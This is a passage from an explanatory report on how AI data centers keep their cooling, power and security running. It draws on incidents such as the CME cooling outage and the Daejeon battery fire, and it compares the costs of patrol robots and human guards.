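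**99.7 × 4,184 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 4.2 seconds**

and a rise of 20°C takes 83 seconds. The volume is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it.

| Coolant per 100 kW rack | Time per 1°C | Time for 20°C |
|---|---|---|
| 50 liters | 2.1 seconds | 42 seconds |
| 100 liters | 4.2 seconds | 1 minute 23 seconds |
| 200 liters | 8.3 seconds | 2 minutes 47 seconds |
| 1,000 liters | 42 seconds | 13 minutes 54 seconds |

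The last row is closer to what happens if the chillers stop but all the pumps keep running, because the building's water then absorbs heat too. Some operators add a tank of cold water to absorb more. The metal in the pipes and servers also absorbs heat, which delays overheating a little.

If the pumps stop, the time is far shorter. Only the coolant inside the cold plates can then absorb much heat, and five liters for a whole rack would warm by 20°C in about four seconds. Pumps therefore need backup power as much as servers do. Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025) describes a UPS failure that stopped all the chillers and water pumps in its data center. Staff then began shutting down computers to reduce the heat.

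A technician can't reach and repair a coolant distribution unit (CDU) in 83 seconds, so the first response has to be automatic. An article in Data Center Dynamics recommends independent cooling loops, pumps and heat exchangers that take over without human help. The chips also slow down or switch off to prevent damage. Cutting a rack's power by 80 percent multiplies the remaining time by five.

On November 20, 2026, CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, powered down some of its computers to reduce heat after a cooling fault at one site, according to outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026), a copy of the company's status notice. Six days later, liquid-cooled nodes in one hall at the same site became unreliable or unavailable, but the copy gives no cause.

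### The CME outage

In November 2025, a cooling failure at a CyrusOne data center in Aurora, Illinois, stopped futures and options trading for almost 11 hours at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, which rented space there. Large AI data centers can use the same kinds of chillers and cooling towers.

| Date and time (Central) | Event |
|---|---|
| November 26 | Workers switch the cooling towers to a cold-weather mode without following the procedure |
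| November 27, 4:19 a.m. | CyrusOne first warns its clients |
| November 27, 8:40 p.m. | CME tells its clients about the outage |
| November 28, 7:30 a.m. | Futures and options trading reopens |
| November 30 | CyrusOne announces stable operation and extra backup cooling |
| December 6 | CyrusOne says that human error caused the failure |

CyrusOne confirmed that on-site staff and contractors had failed to follow standard procedures for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, which overloaded the cooling system, in a statement quoted in Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). The building never lost power. CME said the first attempts to fix the problem made it worse and eventually caused several chillers to fail.

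The detailed report on the outage is confidential, so the exact sequence isn't public. Too little cooling tower capacity probably remained in use. The water returning to the chillers would then have been too warm, raising the refrigerant pressure to the point where chillers shut down. Each chiller that stopped would have left more heat for the others to remove.

The cooling failure developed slowly enough for people to intervene. The first warning came more than 16 hours before CME announced the trading halt, based on the time given in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reports that the temperature inside eventually passed 38°C despite the cold weather. CME could have moved trading to a backup site near New York, but the information it had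 at the time suggested a short outage.

To restore cooling, CyrusOne restarted several chillers at limited capacity, brought in temporary equipment, and sent extra staff, including its top engineers and its chief executive. The TRADE's *UPDATED* (2025) reports when futures and options trading reopened. CME's own trading platform took longer to recover.

The site had advertised backup cooling and the ability to cool with outdoor air below −1°C, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* classifies the outage as a mechanical failure at a single point, and CyrusOne added backup capacity afterward. But by CyrusOne's explanation, the procedure mattered at least as much. A spare chiller helps when another chiller breaks, but much less when a mistake affects the towers all the chillers share.

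Better automation might have prevented the mistake. Carrier Management (2025), which carried Bloomberg's reporting, says the roughly 20-year-old site did not automate critical functions. Industry executives said it lacked basic automatic temperature controls and systems that can override human errors. For example, software could stop workers from taking a tower out of service while the chillers still needed it. Motorized valves could also do the draining, but someone would have to check that no water remained in the pipes.

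CyrusOne also increased the number of on-site engineers in cold weather, revised its procedures and expanded training. This fits Van Loo's older finding that people both prevent and cause many incidents. But adding engineers alone might not have helped, since workers on site made the original mistake and the first, unsuccessful repairs.

### What better control can and can't do

In 2016 Google reported that machine-learning software from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent. By 2018 the software was adjusting cooling equipment directly, under human supervision. Newer liquid-cooled systems also respond quickly to failures. Trane's, for example, automatically switches to a spare unit. Colovore says a liquid-cooled data center it owns in Santa Clara, California, has run for more than ten years without an interruption.

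A controller can't clean a clogged strainer, but it can run the pump faster to compensate. This keeps the chips cool, though it uses more electricity and leaves less pumping capacity in reserve. The controller can also warn a technician that the pressure drop is growing, so the operator can clean strainers when they need it and skip some of the scheduled changes.

Software could also take over part of the inspection. Trane's checklist for a routine visit has 23 items, and about ten are readings, downloads or updates that an engineer could handle remotely. The rest require someone on site to look for drips, feel whether a sensor is loose, tighten wires, examine the insulation or take a coolant sample. Permanent instruments could replace some of these checks, but they would need maintenance of their own.

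Operators can avoid more of the work by choosing different equipment. Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes racks that accept coolant at 45°C, warm enough for dry coolers to release the heat for much of the year. Nvidia says this can reduce annual water use from about 2.6 million gallons per megawatt to almost nothing. A site that no longer needs cooling towers doesn't have to disinfect them or drain them for winter.

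Dry coolers still need clean fins and working fans, and a site in a hot climate may have to keep some chillers. Water in outdoor pipes may need antifreeze, and a technician then has to measure its concentration and top it up. Warmer coolant also leaves less time to respond in an emergency. If the 100-liter loop starts at 45°C instead of 36°C, it reaches a given temperature limit 38 seconds sooner.

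## Maintaining the electrical supply

When the grid fails, automatic equipment switches an AI data center to backup power within seconds, much faster than people could. Some of this equipment sits idle for months and then has to work immediately, so electricians and mechanics regularly inspect, test and replace it.

### From the grid to the rack

On a large campus, the main transformers typically lower the grid voltage to between 10,000 and 35,000 volts. After the switchgear, smaller transformers beside each building lower it to a few hundred volts. The current then passes through the UPS to busbars, thick metal bars that run above the racks. Each rack connects to them through a plug-in box with its own breaker, a switch that opens automatically if the current gets too high.

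On-site gas turbines can feed the same switchgear as the grid. Backup generators connect either to the switchgear or to transfer switches, which move part of the load from one source to another.

Many sites have two separate supply paths, A and B, and connect each rack to both. In normal use, each path carries about half the load. If one fails or an electrician shuts it down for maintenance, the other carries the full load, so a row of racks that draws one megawatt needs one megawatt of capacity on each path. The backup won't work if someone installs more equipment than one path can support.

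### The seconds after a grid failure

At a site with UPS batteries and diesel generators, a grid failure normally sets off this sequence without any human action:

1. The UPS batteries take over within milliseconds, and the servers keep running.
2. Breakers disconnect the site from the grid.
3. Controllers start the generators.
4. Once the generators reach a steady speed and voltage, often after about ten seconds, switches connect them to the site.
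5. Chillers and other large motors restart one after another, because each draws extra current as it starts.
6. The UPS recharges its batteries from the generators.
7. When the grid has been stable for a set time, the switches return the site to it and the generators stop.

A UPS that stores 100 kilowatt-hours can supply one megawatt for six minutes. A backup generator can start well within that time, but if it fails to start, a technician has very little time to find out why.

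Backup power partly failed at a data center in the Netherlands in July (Google Cloud, 2026). A three-millisecond voltage drop tripped the grid breakers on both supply paths. The site's backup machines use a heavy spinning rotor instead of batteries to supply power until a diesel engine takes over. The machine on path B worked, but the one on path A had faulty electrical components. Two rows of computers then switched to path B, but a third overloaded a breaker and lost power completely, apparently because its load differed from the plan. The cooling also failed.

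Workers had to step in where the automation had failed. They switched the cooling pumps to manual control and connected a portable UPS to the chiller controllers. They also checked two power panels before turning them back on, and reset the tripped breakers after confirming that the fault was isolated. More than six hours after the voltage drop, a technician arrived to restart the console servers, which engineers use to reach other machines remotely. The disruption to three Google services spanned almost 15 hours, and the longest outage of any one service lasted about 13 hours.

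Other parts of the sequence can fail too. In October 2026, a controller fault at a London site stopped the generators from taking the load, and the UPS batteries ran out. The disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes (Google Cloud, 2026). In March 2025, UPS batteries failed at a Google site near Columbus, Ohio, causing an outage of 6 hours and 10 minutes, according to TechRadar's *A major Google Cloud outage was caused by uninterruptible power supplies being...interrupted* (2025). Techzine's *Emergency systems cause Google Cloud outage* adds that the broken UPS probably also blocked power from the generators, so technicians had to bypass it.

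Bypassing a failed uninterruptible power supply (UPS) restores power but leaves the equipment unprotected. Staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory traced a 2025 failure, which also stopped the cooling, to a blown inverter, the part of a UPS that turns battery power into alternating current. They connected the affected equipment directly to the grid, knowing that any significant dip in the supply could then shut down the computers.

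Operators rarely publish reports on the times everything worked, so these cases don't show how often the automatic sequence fails.

### Inspection and testing

The main American standard for this work is NFPA 70B, written by the National Fire Protection Association, a private organization. The current edition, NFPA's *Standard for Electrical Equipment Maintenance* (2025), came out last December. Most of the intervals below come from Vertiv's *NFPA 70B*, which reproduces the table from the 2023 edition. The interval for transfer switches comes from NFPA (2024), a draft of the changes for the current edition.

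| Equipment | Work | Months between jobs: condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equipment | Infrared scan | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Switchgear | Visual inspection | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Switchgear | Cleaning, servicing, electrical tests | 60 | 36 | 12 |
| Circuit breakers | Inspection, cleaning, servicing, electrical tests | 60 | 36 | 12 |
| UPS | Visual inspection | 6 | 3 | 1 |
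| UPS | Cleaning, servicing, electrical tests | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Standby batteries | Inspection, cleaning, electrical tests | 60 | 36 | 12 |
| Transfer switches | Visual inspection | 12 | 6 | 3 |

Equipment in condition 1 looks new, is clean and dry, and has no unresolved warnings. Equipment falls into condition 3 if, for example, it has missed two maintenance cycles in a row. The owner also rates how critical the equipment is and how harsh its surroundings are, and the worst of the three ratings determines how often it needs maintenance. A new UPS may therefore need service every three months if many servers depend on it.

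The table applies only when the manufacturer gives no schedule. This matters most for batteries, since five years between inspections would be a long time for a part that may last only ten.

For an infrared scan, a worker points a thermal camera at the electrical connections to look for hot spots. A loose or corroded joint has a higher resistance, and it heats up according to the formula

**heat = current² × resistance**

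At 1,000 amps, a good joint with a resistance of 10 millionths of an ohm gives off 10 watts of heat. If the resistance rises tenfold, so does the heat, to 100 watts. Heat also rises with the square of the current, so the same joint at 40 percent load gives off only 16 percent as much. A scan can therefore easily miss a fault when the servers are idle, and NFPA's draft advises against scanning below 40 percent load.

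To test a breaker, an electrician takes it out of service, cleans and lubricates it, passes a test current through it, and measures how quickly it opens. Sensors can often check the batteries' voltage and connections continuously, but people have to remove and replace old batteries. If batteries last ten years, a site replaces a tenth of them in an average year.

NFPA 70B uses mandatory wording but isn't a law. According to Reliamag's *NFPA 70B Compliance*, it binds a site only if a government adopts it, a regulation incorporates it, or a contract or insurer requires it. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, has not adopted the standard, but can sometimes use it as evidence that an employer should have recognized a hazard.

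### Generators, fuel and turbines

A dead starting battery, a stuck valve or a coolant leak can keep a generator from starting, so operators run their generators regularly to catch these faults. NFPA 110, the standard for emergency generators, requires weekly inspections and monthly runs under load.

| Work under NFPA 110 | Interval |
|---|---|
| Inspection | Weekly |
| Run of at least 30 minutes, usually at 30 percent of rated power or more | Monthly |
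| Fuel quality test | At least yearly |
| Longer load test, where failure could cost lives | Every 36 months |

The monthly run also tests the switching. According to *Generator*, guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, the test has to begin with a real or simulated power failure. A test doesn't count if staff let the engine run before connecting the load, because in an emergency a cold generator has to supply power within ten seconds.

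Diesel engines that run at light load collect carbon. The Kansas Office of the State Fire Marshal's *Fire Fact 082 Generator Testing* describes a yearly test that removes much of it. A contractor brings in a load bank, which is essentially a large electric heater, connects it to the generator, and runs the engine harder than the building would.

Stored diesel also goes bad. Bell Performance, which sells fuel treatments, says in *What NFPA 110 requires for stored generator fuel* that owners must use the fuel before it goes stale, treat it, or replace it. A pump can circulate and filter the fuel automatically, but someone usually takes a sample and sends it to a laboratory.

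NFPA 110 is binding on US hospitals. According to the Minnesota Department of Health (2016), they must run their generators monthly to keep their federal certification and state license. Similar rules cover some other buildings, including hotels (Minnesota Department of Public Safety, *Hotel emergency generator testing and inspections*). A data center's generators mostly protect computers, so the standard is generally advisory for them unless a local code, contract or insurer requires it. Generators that also power emergency lighting or fire alarms may come under stricter rules.

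During a long outage, a data center's diesel generators need fuel deliveries. A large generator burns roughly 0.25 liters per kilowatt-hour, so a 150-megawatt site would use about 37,500 liters an hour. Once its tanks ran low, it would need a 30,000-liter truckload every 48 minutes. Each delivery would require a driver and someone on site to receive the fuel.

Turbines that burn gas from a pipeline need no fuel deliveries, but they do need specialist mechanics to clean the compressor, inspect the hot parts with a small camera and replace worn ones. Manufacturers commonly schedule major work on the hot parts after about 25,000 hours of operation, which a turbine in constant use reaches in less than three years. A backup turbine runs far less, so its maintenance schedule may depend more on its age and number of starts.

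Routine electrical work takes few people as long as the equipment stays in good condition. Suppose the 150-megawatt site has 200 UPS units, 2,000 large breakers and 60 diesel generators. The table uses illustrative figures of 16 labor hours to service a UPS, six to test a breaker, 15 minutes for each weekly generator check and an hour for each monthly run.

| Work | Hours a year, condition 1 | Hours a year, condition 3 |
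|---|---|---|
| UPS service | 3,200 | 12,800 |
| Breaker tests | 2,400 | 12,000 |
| Generator checks and runs | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| **Total** | **7,100** | **26,300** |
| Employees, at 1,300 productive hours each | 5.5 | 20 |

The totals exclude repairs, battery replacement, and work on transformers and turbines. Contractors do much of this work, so it may add few employees to the site's own payroll.

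### Arc flash and lockout-tagout

An arc flash happens when current jumps through the air between two conductors, or from a conductor to grounded metal. A dropped tool or damaged insulation can start one. The extreme heat, pressure waves and molten metal it produces can burn or kill a worker (Krueger, *Maintenance Matters*, 2026). Krueger, who directs codes and standards for an electrical contractors' association, says routine inspection could have caught the cause of many such accidents.

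Poor maintenance can also make an arc flash worse. The energy released is roughly the power of the arc multiplied by its duration. If a dirty breaker takes half a second to cut the current instead of a twentieth of a second, the worker is exposed to about ten times as much energy.

The safest protection is to work on equipment with no power. Electricians use a procedure called lockout-tagout:

1. Find every source that can feed the circuit, including the other supply path, the generators and the batteries.
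2. Open the switches that disconnect those sources.
3. Put a padlock and a name tag on each switch so that nobody can close it.
4. Check a voltage tester on a live source, use it on the circuit, and then check the tester again.
5. If necessary, connect the conductors to ground in case power returns.

Turning off a breaker from a control room is only part of making a circuit safe to work on. The switch may have failed to open fully, the drawing may be wrong, or another source may still feed the circuit. Batteries are especially difficult because they keep their voltage even after an electrician disconnects everything around them, so workers have to divide a battery bank into smaller sections and insulate the exposed terminals.

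NFPA 70B allows only qualified people to maintain electrical equipment. They need training in the particular task, equipment and hazards, and more training if they do a task less than once a year. Trainees can do specific jobs under supervision once they have shown they can do them safely. Employers must check at least once a year that workers follow the procedures.

These rules mainly protect workers, so a robot that could do the work would remove much of the danger. The robot would still have to isolate the right circuit, because a mistake could destroy equipment or cut power to a data hall. People already make such mistakes. VA OIG, the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, recommended that the department put covers and warning labels on breakers at all its data centers to stop people from tripping them by accident.

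Shutting down one supply path for safety also leaves the computers with less backup. Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026) describes an outage at one of the company's AI cloud sites during planned work on March 10. Some racks temporarily depended on a UPS, which ran out of charge. Transfer switches in the racks then switched incorrectly and failed, cutting the power. The electrical contractor continued working, and three more short interruptions disrupted services that were recovering. Customers had problems for about nine and a half hours. Nebius now plans to stop such work after any unexpected interruption until someone has reassessed the risk.

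### Remote breakers and thermal sensors

Many large breakers slide in and out of switchgear on rails, and moving them is called racking. Racking is dangerous because a misaligned breaker can cause an arc as its contacts meet or separate. With remote racking, a motor moves the breaker while the electrician stands at a distance. NFPA's draft lists remote racking, remote controls, and permanently installed voltage testers among the design options for reducing danger during maintenance.

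Remote racking protects the electrician but saves little labor. With a portable unit, someone has to attach the motor first. Once the breaker is out, people still have to lift it, clean it, test it and put it back.

Thermal sensors can replace more of the routine work. Eaton, which makes electrical equipment, points out that the 2026 edition of NFPA 70B accepts permanent temperature sensors as an alternative to infrared scans. In May, IEEE (2026), an engineering association, published a guide to using such sensors in switchgear. The sensors take readings continuously, including at full load, and nobody has to open a panel near live conductors.

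When a sensor detects a hot joint, an electrician has to isolate the circuit and then clean, tighten or replace the joint. NFPA's draft limits retightening to 90 percent of a bolt's original torque. Sensors mainly save inspection time and help operators decide which repairs to do first, but they also add devices that can break.

### The Daejeon fire

On September 26, 2025, workers at South Korea's government data center in Daejeon were moving lithium-ion UPS batteries from a fifth-floor server room to the basement when one of the batteries caught fire. The fire and the shutdown that followed stopped 709 government computer systems, and restoring them all took 95 days.

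The move was a safety measure. When the center opened in 2005, it had a separate battery room in its basement, but after 2012 it began keeping batteries in the server rooms. The National Information Resources Service, which runs the Daejeon site, decided to move them back to the basement after a fire at a private data center in 2022. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report by South Korea's national AI strategy committee, is the source for this history and the timeline below.

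| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| September 26, about 8:15 p.m. | A battery catches fire |
| 11:02 p.m. | Staff cut power to the burning server room |
| September 27, 2:50–6:20 a.m. | Staff shut down all the systems |
| 6 p.m. | Firefighters finish putting out the fire |
| September 28, 8 p.m. | Staff begin restoring systems |
| October 5–17 | Workers finish cleaning dust from a neighboring server room and eight storage units |
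| November 14 | 693 systems are working again in Daejeon |
| December 30 | The last 16 are working at another center, in Daegu |

Accounts of the fire differ on some details. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) calls the job a battery replacement, but the contract was to relocate the batteries. Uptime Institute's *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025) places the first burning battery in the basement, which conflicts with the government's account and with the destruction of the fifth-floor room.

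South Korea's audit board reported in September 2026 that the service had hired two companies for 3.04 billion won, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026). One passed its share of the work to the other, which illegally subcontracted its own share to a third company. The third company then hired two firms that weren't registered for electrical work to transport, dismantle and reinstall the batteries. The service heard in August that outside workers were coming but didn't check who they were. It also didn't require a work plan, and the batteries' manufacturer wasn't there to help.

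The auditors presume that sparks between two battery racks started the fire. The workers had not fully cut power to the racks or properly insulated the cable terminals. Soon after the fire, the service said the power had been turned off 40 minutes before the sparks appeared, according to Asia Business Daily. Both accounts could be partly true, because turning off the supply to a battery does not discharge it.

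The batteries were also old. They had arrived in August 2014 with a recommended life of ten years, and the supplier had advised replacing them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Police Deploy Lithium Battery Investigators*. Their age may have made the fire more likely, but the audit points to how the workers handled them.

Other decisions increased the damage. Five months earlier, an official had refused a fire inspection because the server rooms were a security zone. During the fire, staff took almost three hours to cut power to the room and asked firefighters not to use water, fearing damage to the computers. The fire burned 384 battery packs, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way*, and took more than 200 firefighters nearly 22 hours to put out.

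Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that the fire destroyed 96 systems, none of which had a standby server elsewhere. The shutdown stopped the remaining systems and disrupted postal services, mobile identity cards and cremation bookings. G-Drive, a file storage service for government staff, had no backup and lost about eight years of data.

Recovery required workers to restore the air conditioning, clean dust from equipment and replace burned machines before software engineers could restart everything. The government approved 178.2 billion won in emergency funds, including 130.3 billion for computing equipment. Poor planning added to the delay. Twelve of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to restore because staff had concentrated on the worst-damaged rooms. The audit put the total damage at about 351.1 billion won ($260 million), nearly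 six times the service's own estimate.

South Korea has since required fire-resistant walls between batteries and computers in public data centers, and it plans to close the Daejeon site by 2030. The walls can keep a mistake during battery work from destroying the servers, but the work itself is still dangerous.

### Meta's power-loss tests

Software can prevent much of the disruption from an event like the Daejeon fire if copies of each service run elsewhere. In 2026 Meta described tests in which it suddenly cuts power to an entire region, a group of data center buildings that share power and network connections. A region is 50 to 60 times as large as the part of a site that Meta normally expects to lose in one failure.

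Meta's engineers first ran tests on regions not yet in use, then on small new ones, and eventually cut power to large regions running AI and storage systems. They did not move any work away beforehand. They waited about as long as it would take to respond to a real emergency, then set Meta's global software to stop sending work there. Batteries in the racks gave servers time to save data from memory.

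Restarting was harder than shutting down. Twine, the software that starts Meta's other programs, depends on several services that Twine itself has to start. Meta now checks for such circular dependencies before it installs new software, and has built a recovery tool that can start Twine separately. In another case, a shutdown signal turned off the programs that were coordinating the shutdown, so Meta changed those programs to ignore the signal.

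In these tests, the company accepts brief errors and a limited number of failed racks, but not lost data, permanent damage to the building's equipment or lasting problems in other regions. Technicians have to repair any rack that doesn't come back online. A real power failure can require much more work, because electricians have to find and isolate the fault before they restore power, as they did at the site in the Netherlands.

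Moving the work elsewhere also requires enough free computers. A website can run from another region that already holds a copy, but a training job that fills most of a campus may be too large for any other available site. In that case, its checkpoint can survive the power failure, but training cannot resume until people repair the electrical equipment.

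## Guarding the site and controlling access

Repairs bring outsiders into a data center, including electricians, battery crews and drivers with spare parts. Security involves deciding who gets in, watching what they do, and responding to anyone who shouldn't be there. Sensors now handle most of the watching, but people still make most of the decisions and carry out nearly all of the responses.

### From the fence to the rack

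A contractor who comes to service a pump at a large site typically goes through these steps:

1. The contractor drives up to a fence with cameras and motion sensors, which guards or robots also patrol.
2. At the gate, a guard compares the contractor's identity document with a list of expected visitors and may search the vehicle.
3. In the lobby, staff check the work order and issue a temporary badge.
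4. The contractor goes through a double-door entry, a small chamber whose second door opens only after the first has closed. Cameras or weight sensors check that only one person is inside.
5. An employee escorts the contractor to the pump and stays until the job is done.
6. If the job is in a colocation hall, the escort unlocks the cage around the tenant's racks, and sometimes the rack itself.
7. On the way out, a guard takes back the badge and checks that no drives or other hardware are leaving without permission.

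Regular employees can often get from the gate to the data hall with only a badge and a fingerprint or eye scan. Visitors take more labor, mostly because someone has to escort them. If an outside firm serviced 200 coolant distribution units twice a year, at four hours per unit each time, escorting its technicians would take 1,600 hours, more than one employee's productive time for a year. Many operators reduce escorting by vetting regular contractors and giving them their own badges.

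These checks protect against incompetence as well as theft. At Daejeon, a guard with a list of approved firms might have turned away the unregistered companies that came to move the batteries.

### Detecting a problem and dealing with it

| Event | What sensors and software do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone climbs the fence | Detect movement and show the video to an operator | Judge the threat, challenge the person, call the police |
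| A repair crew arrives at night | Check badges against a list | Confirm that the job is real, decide about anyone not on the list, provide an escort |
| A door alarm goes off | Locate the door and bring up the nearest camera | Find out why and secure the door |
| Smoke appears in a battery room | Sound the alarm, unlock exits, alert the fire department | Meet the firefighters, isolate circuits, say what is still live |
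| A truck brings new servers | Read the license plate | Check the seals and paperwork, unload, sign for the cargo |

Some of the work in the last column doesn't have to happen on site. An operator hundreds of kilometers away can question a driver over an intercom and open a gate, which is how EdgeConneX manages its small sites. Police can deal with an intruder if they arrive soon enough.

A fire is harder to manage from a distance. Firefighters need someone who knows the building and has the authority to shut it down. At Daejeon, staff on site still took almost three hours to cut power to the burning room.

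### Robot patrols

The two best-known patrol robots walk on four legs. Boston Dynamics' Spot can climb stairs, carry about 14 kilograms of equipment and work at temperatures from −20 to 55°C, according to *Lessons Learned from Letting the DroneDogs Out*, an article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals. *Philly's Robot Dogs Are Here. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Steinberg, 2026) describes its rival, Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, which weighs 48 kilograms and has cameras, microphones, and thermal and chemical sensors. An optional arm can turn a doorknob. In 2025, police in Pennsylvania steered a Vision 60 around a house where an armed suspect was hiding and rammed the back door with it, distracting him while officers went in.

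Novva, a data center company, has used two Spot robots at its campus in West Jordan, Utah, since 2021. Utah Business reports that the size of the 100-acre campus makes regular patrols difficult for people. The robots follow set routes. According to Novva, they measure the air temperature in server rooms, read meters, and alert staff to equipment that is too hot. They also look for vehicles without license plates and compare visitors' faces with a list of authorized people. If a face isn't on the list, the robot sends a picture and its location to the control center, where staff decide what to do. Novva gives no figures for false alarms or missed intruders.

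Other data centers want robots for equipment inspection, site mapping and construction monitoring as well as security, Boston Dynamics told Business Insider (Angelo, 2026, *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece*). A robot on patrol can also check pumps for leaks, so the maintenance budget could cover part of its cost.

Asylon, a security company that adapts Spot and also flies drones, has about 25 customers and 50 robots, according to The Next Web's *Security guards quit at nearly twice the rate of other workers* (2026). Its chief executive, Damon Henry, estimates that the robots can navigate about 90 percent of a typical patrol by themselves. Remote operators take over at crosswalks, doorways and other difficult places, and a person checks every possible threat.

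On December 24, 2023, one of Asylon's legged robots found a woman with bolt cutters who had cut through the fence of a utility yard in California. She threw rocks at the robot, tried to push it over, chased it, and then tried to take some spools of copper cable. An operator watching the video alerted the guards on site, and she fled without the cable as they began to respond. The robot found her and possibly delayed her, but it could not detain her, so the yard still needed guards nearby.

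The evidence that robots reduce crime is thin. Henry says theft and vandalism fell to zero at an Atlanta stadium within a couple of months of a robot's arrival. *This $17 Million Robot Security Deal Might Be The Biggest Ever* (Koetsier, 2026) mentions a 13 percent drop in crime indices at logistics companies that use Asylon's systems. Neither claim includes a comparison with similar sites without robots.

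Some earlier security robots did badly. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, a joint investigation with Proof News, found at least 21 deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Most of the canceled deployments used wheeled robots from Knightscope, often in public places such as a park or a subway station. A fenced data center is easier for a robot to patrol, because almost anyone near the fence at night is worth reporting. But San Antonio's airport tested a Knightscope robot on two jobs data centers also need done, checking badges and responding to door alarms. The robot struggled with both, and the airport ended the trial after about a month.

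### What a robot costs compared with a guard

Nearly all the prices come from companies that sell robots.

| Item | Price | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Spot, to buy | $175,000–300,000 | Boston Dynamics |
| Vision 60, to buy | from $165,000 | Ghost Robotics |
| Asylon's robot service, per year | $120,000–170,000 | Asylon |
| One guard, per year | about $150,000 | Ghost Robotics |
| One guard post staffed around the clock, per year | about $250,000 | Asylon |
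| A guard's average pay, per year | about $40,000 | US Bureau of Labor Statistics |

*Data Centers Are Deploying $175,000 Robot Dogs for Security* (Small, 2026) gives the starting price of the Vision 60. Asylon's price for its service seems reliable because it matches an October 2026 contract, in which the security firm Securitas agreed to pay Asylon $17 million over five years for 26 robots and drones at an American critical infrastructure organization. That is about $131,000 per machine per year.

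The figures for guards are less consistent. Staffing a post around the clock takes about five people, whose pay alone would total $200,000 at the average rate, so Asylon's figure of $250,000 is plausible. Ghost Robotics' figure of $150,000 is almost four times what a guard earns but too little for a full post, so it is unclear how many hours it covers. In an interview quoted in eWeek's *Meet the $300K Robot Dogs Guarding Massive Data Centers*, Ghost Robotics' chief growth officer suggests replacing two guards, at a combined $300,000, with one guard and a robot.

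Suppose a site has four posts: two gates, a control room and a patrol. The table below shows what happens if one of Asylon's robots takes over the entire patrol.

| | Four guard posts | Three guard posts and a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Guards employed | 20 | 15 |
| Remote operators employed | 0 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Cost per year | $1,000,000 | $870,000–920,000 |

One Asylon operator supervises six to eight robots, and covering one seat around the clock takes five operators, which gives the fraction in the second row. The site saves 8 to 13 percent of its guarding costs.

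A patrol robot can replace a guard only if the remaining guards can respond when it finds something. A guard who leaves the gate to chase an intruder has to leave it either open or closed to everyone, and the control room operator can't leave to respond either. If the site has to keep a guard free to respond, it saves nothing on guards and also has to pay for the robot. The patrol may still improve, since the robot can make more rounds and the guard can wait indoors.

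A robot's purchase price is only part of its cost. A $175,000 Spot that lasted five years would cost $35,000 a year, far less than Asylon charges for its service, which suggests that most of the expense is maintenance, software and the people who watch the video. ASIS International reports that several of Asylon's robots have each walked more than 10,000 miles, but needed repairs along the way. Boston Dynamics estimates that Spot pays for itself within two years, which would require savings of $87,500 to $150,000 a year after all these costs.

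The savings matter little to a large AI company in any case. If each of 12,500 GPU servers costs $300,000, the servers at one site are worth $3.75 billion, and $1 million a year for guards is about 0.03 percent of that.

### Fewer guards, but still some

No large data center appears to have replaced all its guards with robots. Novva's robots report to people in a control center. Asylon's contract with Securitas combines robots with human teams on site and elsewhere. Boston Dynamics presents robot patrols as extra coverage for on-site staff. Knightscope has even bought a company that supplies human guards.

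Some of Asylon's customers have reduced the number of guards they need by not filling vacant posts. Vacancies are common because guards in the United States earn a median of less than $19 an hour and often leave. The Next Web cites a University of California, Berkeley, study that put annual turnover at 89 percent in 2024, compared with 66 percent across the private sector. Asylon's largest customer can staff only 75 percent of the guard hours it needs. If it needs about a million hours a year, the gap equals 28 posts staffed around the clock. Robots that fill such a gap improve security without replacing anyone, and the customer spends more than before.

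### Rules that call for a person

Most security standards require an operator to control access but let either guards or machines do it. SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use, allows either guards or access control devices at entrances. An optional addition requires guards "24 hours per day, 7 days per week", but none of the catalogue's standard sets of controls includes it, not even the one for the most sensitive unclassified systems. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's standard, requires an escort for visitors at all times in areas that handle card data, and an operator can comply by sending someone to meet each visitor.

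Rules for classified information are much stricter. If a US site keeps Top Secret material in an open storage area without other layers of security around it, federal regulations require that "personnel responding to the alarm shall arrive within 5 minutes". With those layers, the limit is 15 minutes. The five-minute limit practically requires guards on or next to the site, so a robot could replace the guards who patrol but not those who respond to alarms. Most commercial AI data centers don't hold such material.

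Fire rules mostly require people when equipment is out of order. Under the International Fire Code, which many American states and cities have adopted, if a required sprinkler or alarm system stops working, a fire official can require the owner to either evacuate the building or provide "an approved fire watch", meaning people whose only duty is to patrol and look for fires. The watch protects occupants, so a data center with nobody inside might not need one. Under the US fire alarm code, NFPA 72, companies that provide the highest level of remote monitoring must get someone to the site within two hours if they have to reset equipment by hand after an alarm.

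Uptime recommends, but does not require, keeping one or two qualified operators on site at all times. Insurers can impose stricter conditions, but these are in private contracts and vary by site. The usual legal and security standards would therefore probably allow an ordinary commercial data center to operate without resident guards, provided that someone could get there quickly.

### Drone attacks

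Guards and fences do not protect a data center from an attack from the air. In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. According to The Stack, this was apparently the first physical attack of its kind on a hyperscale data center.

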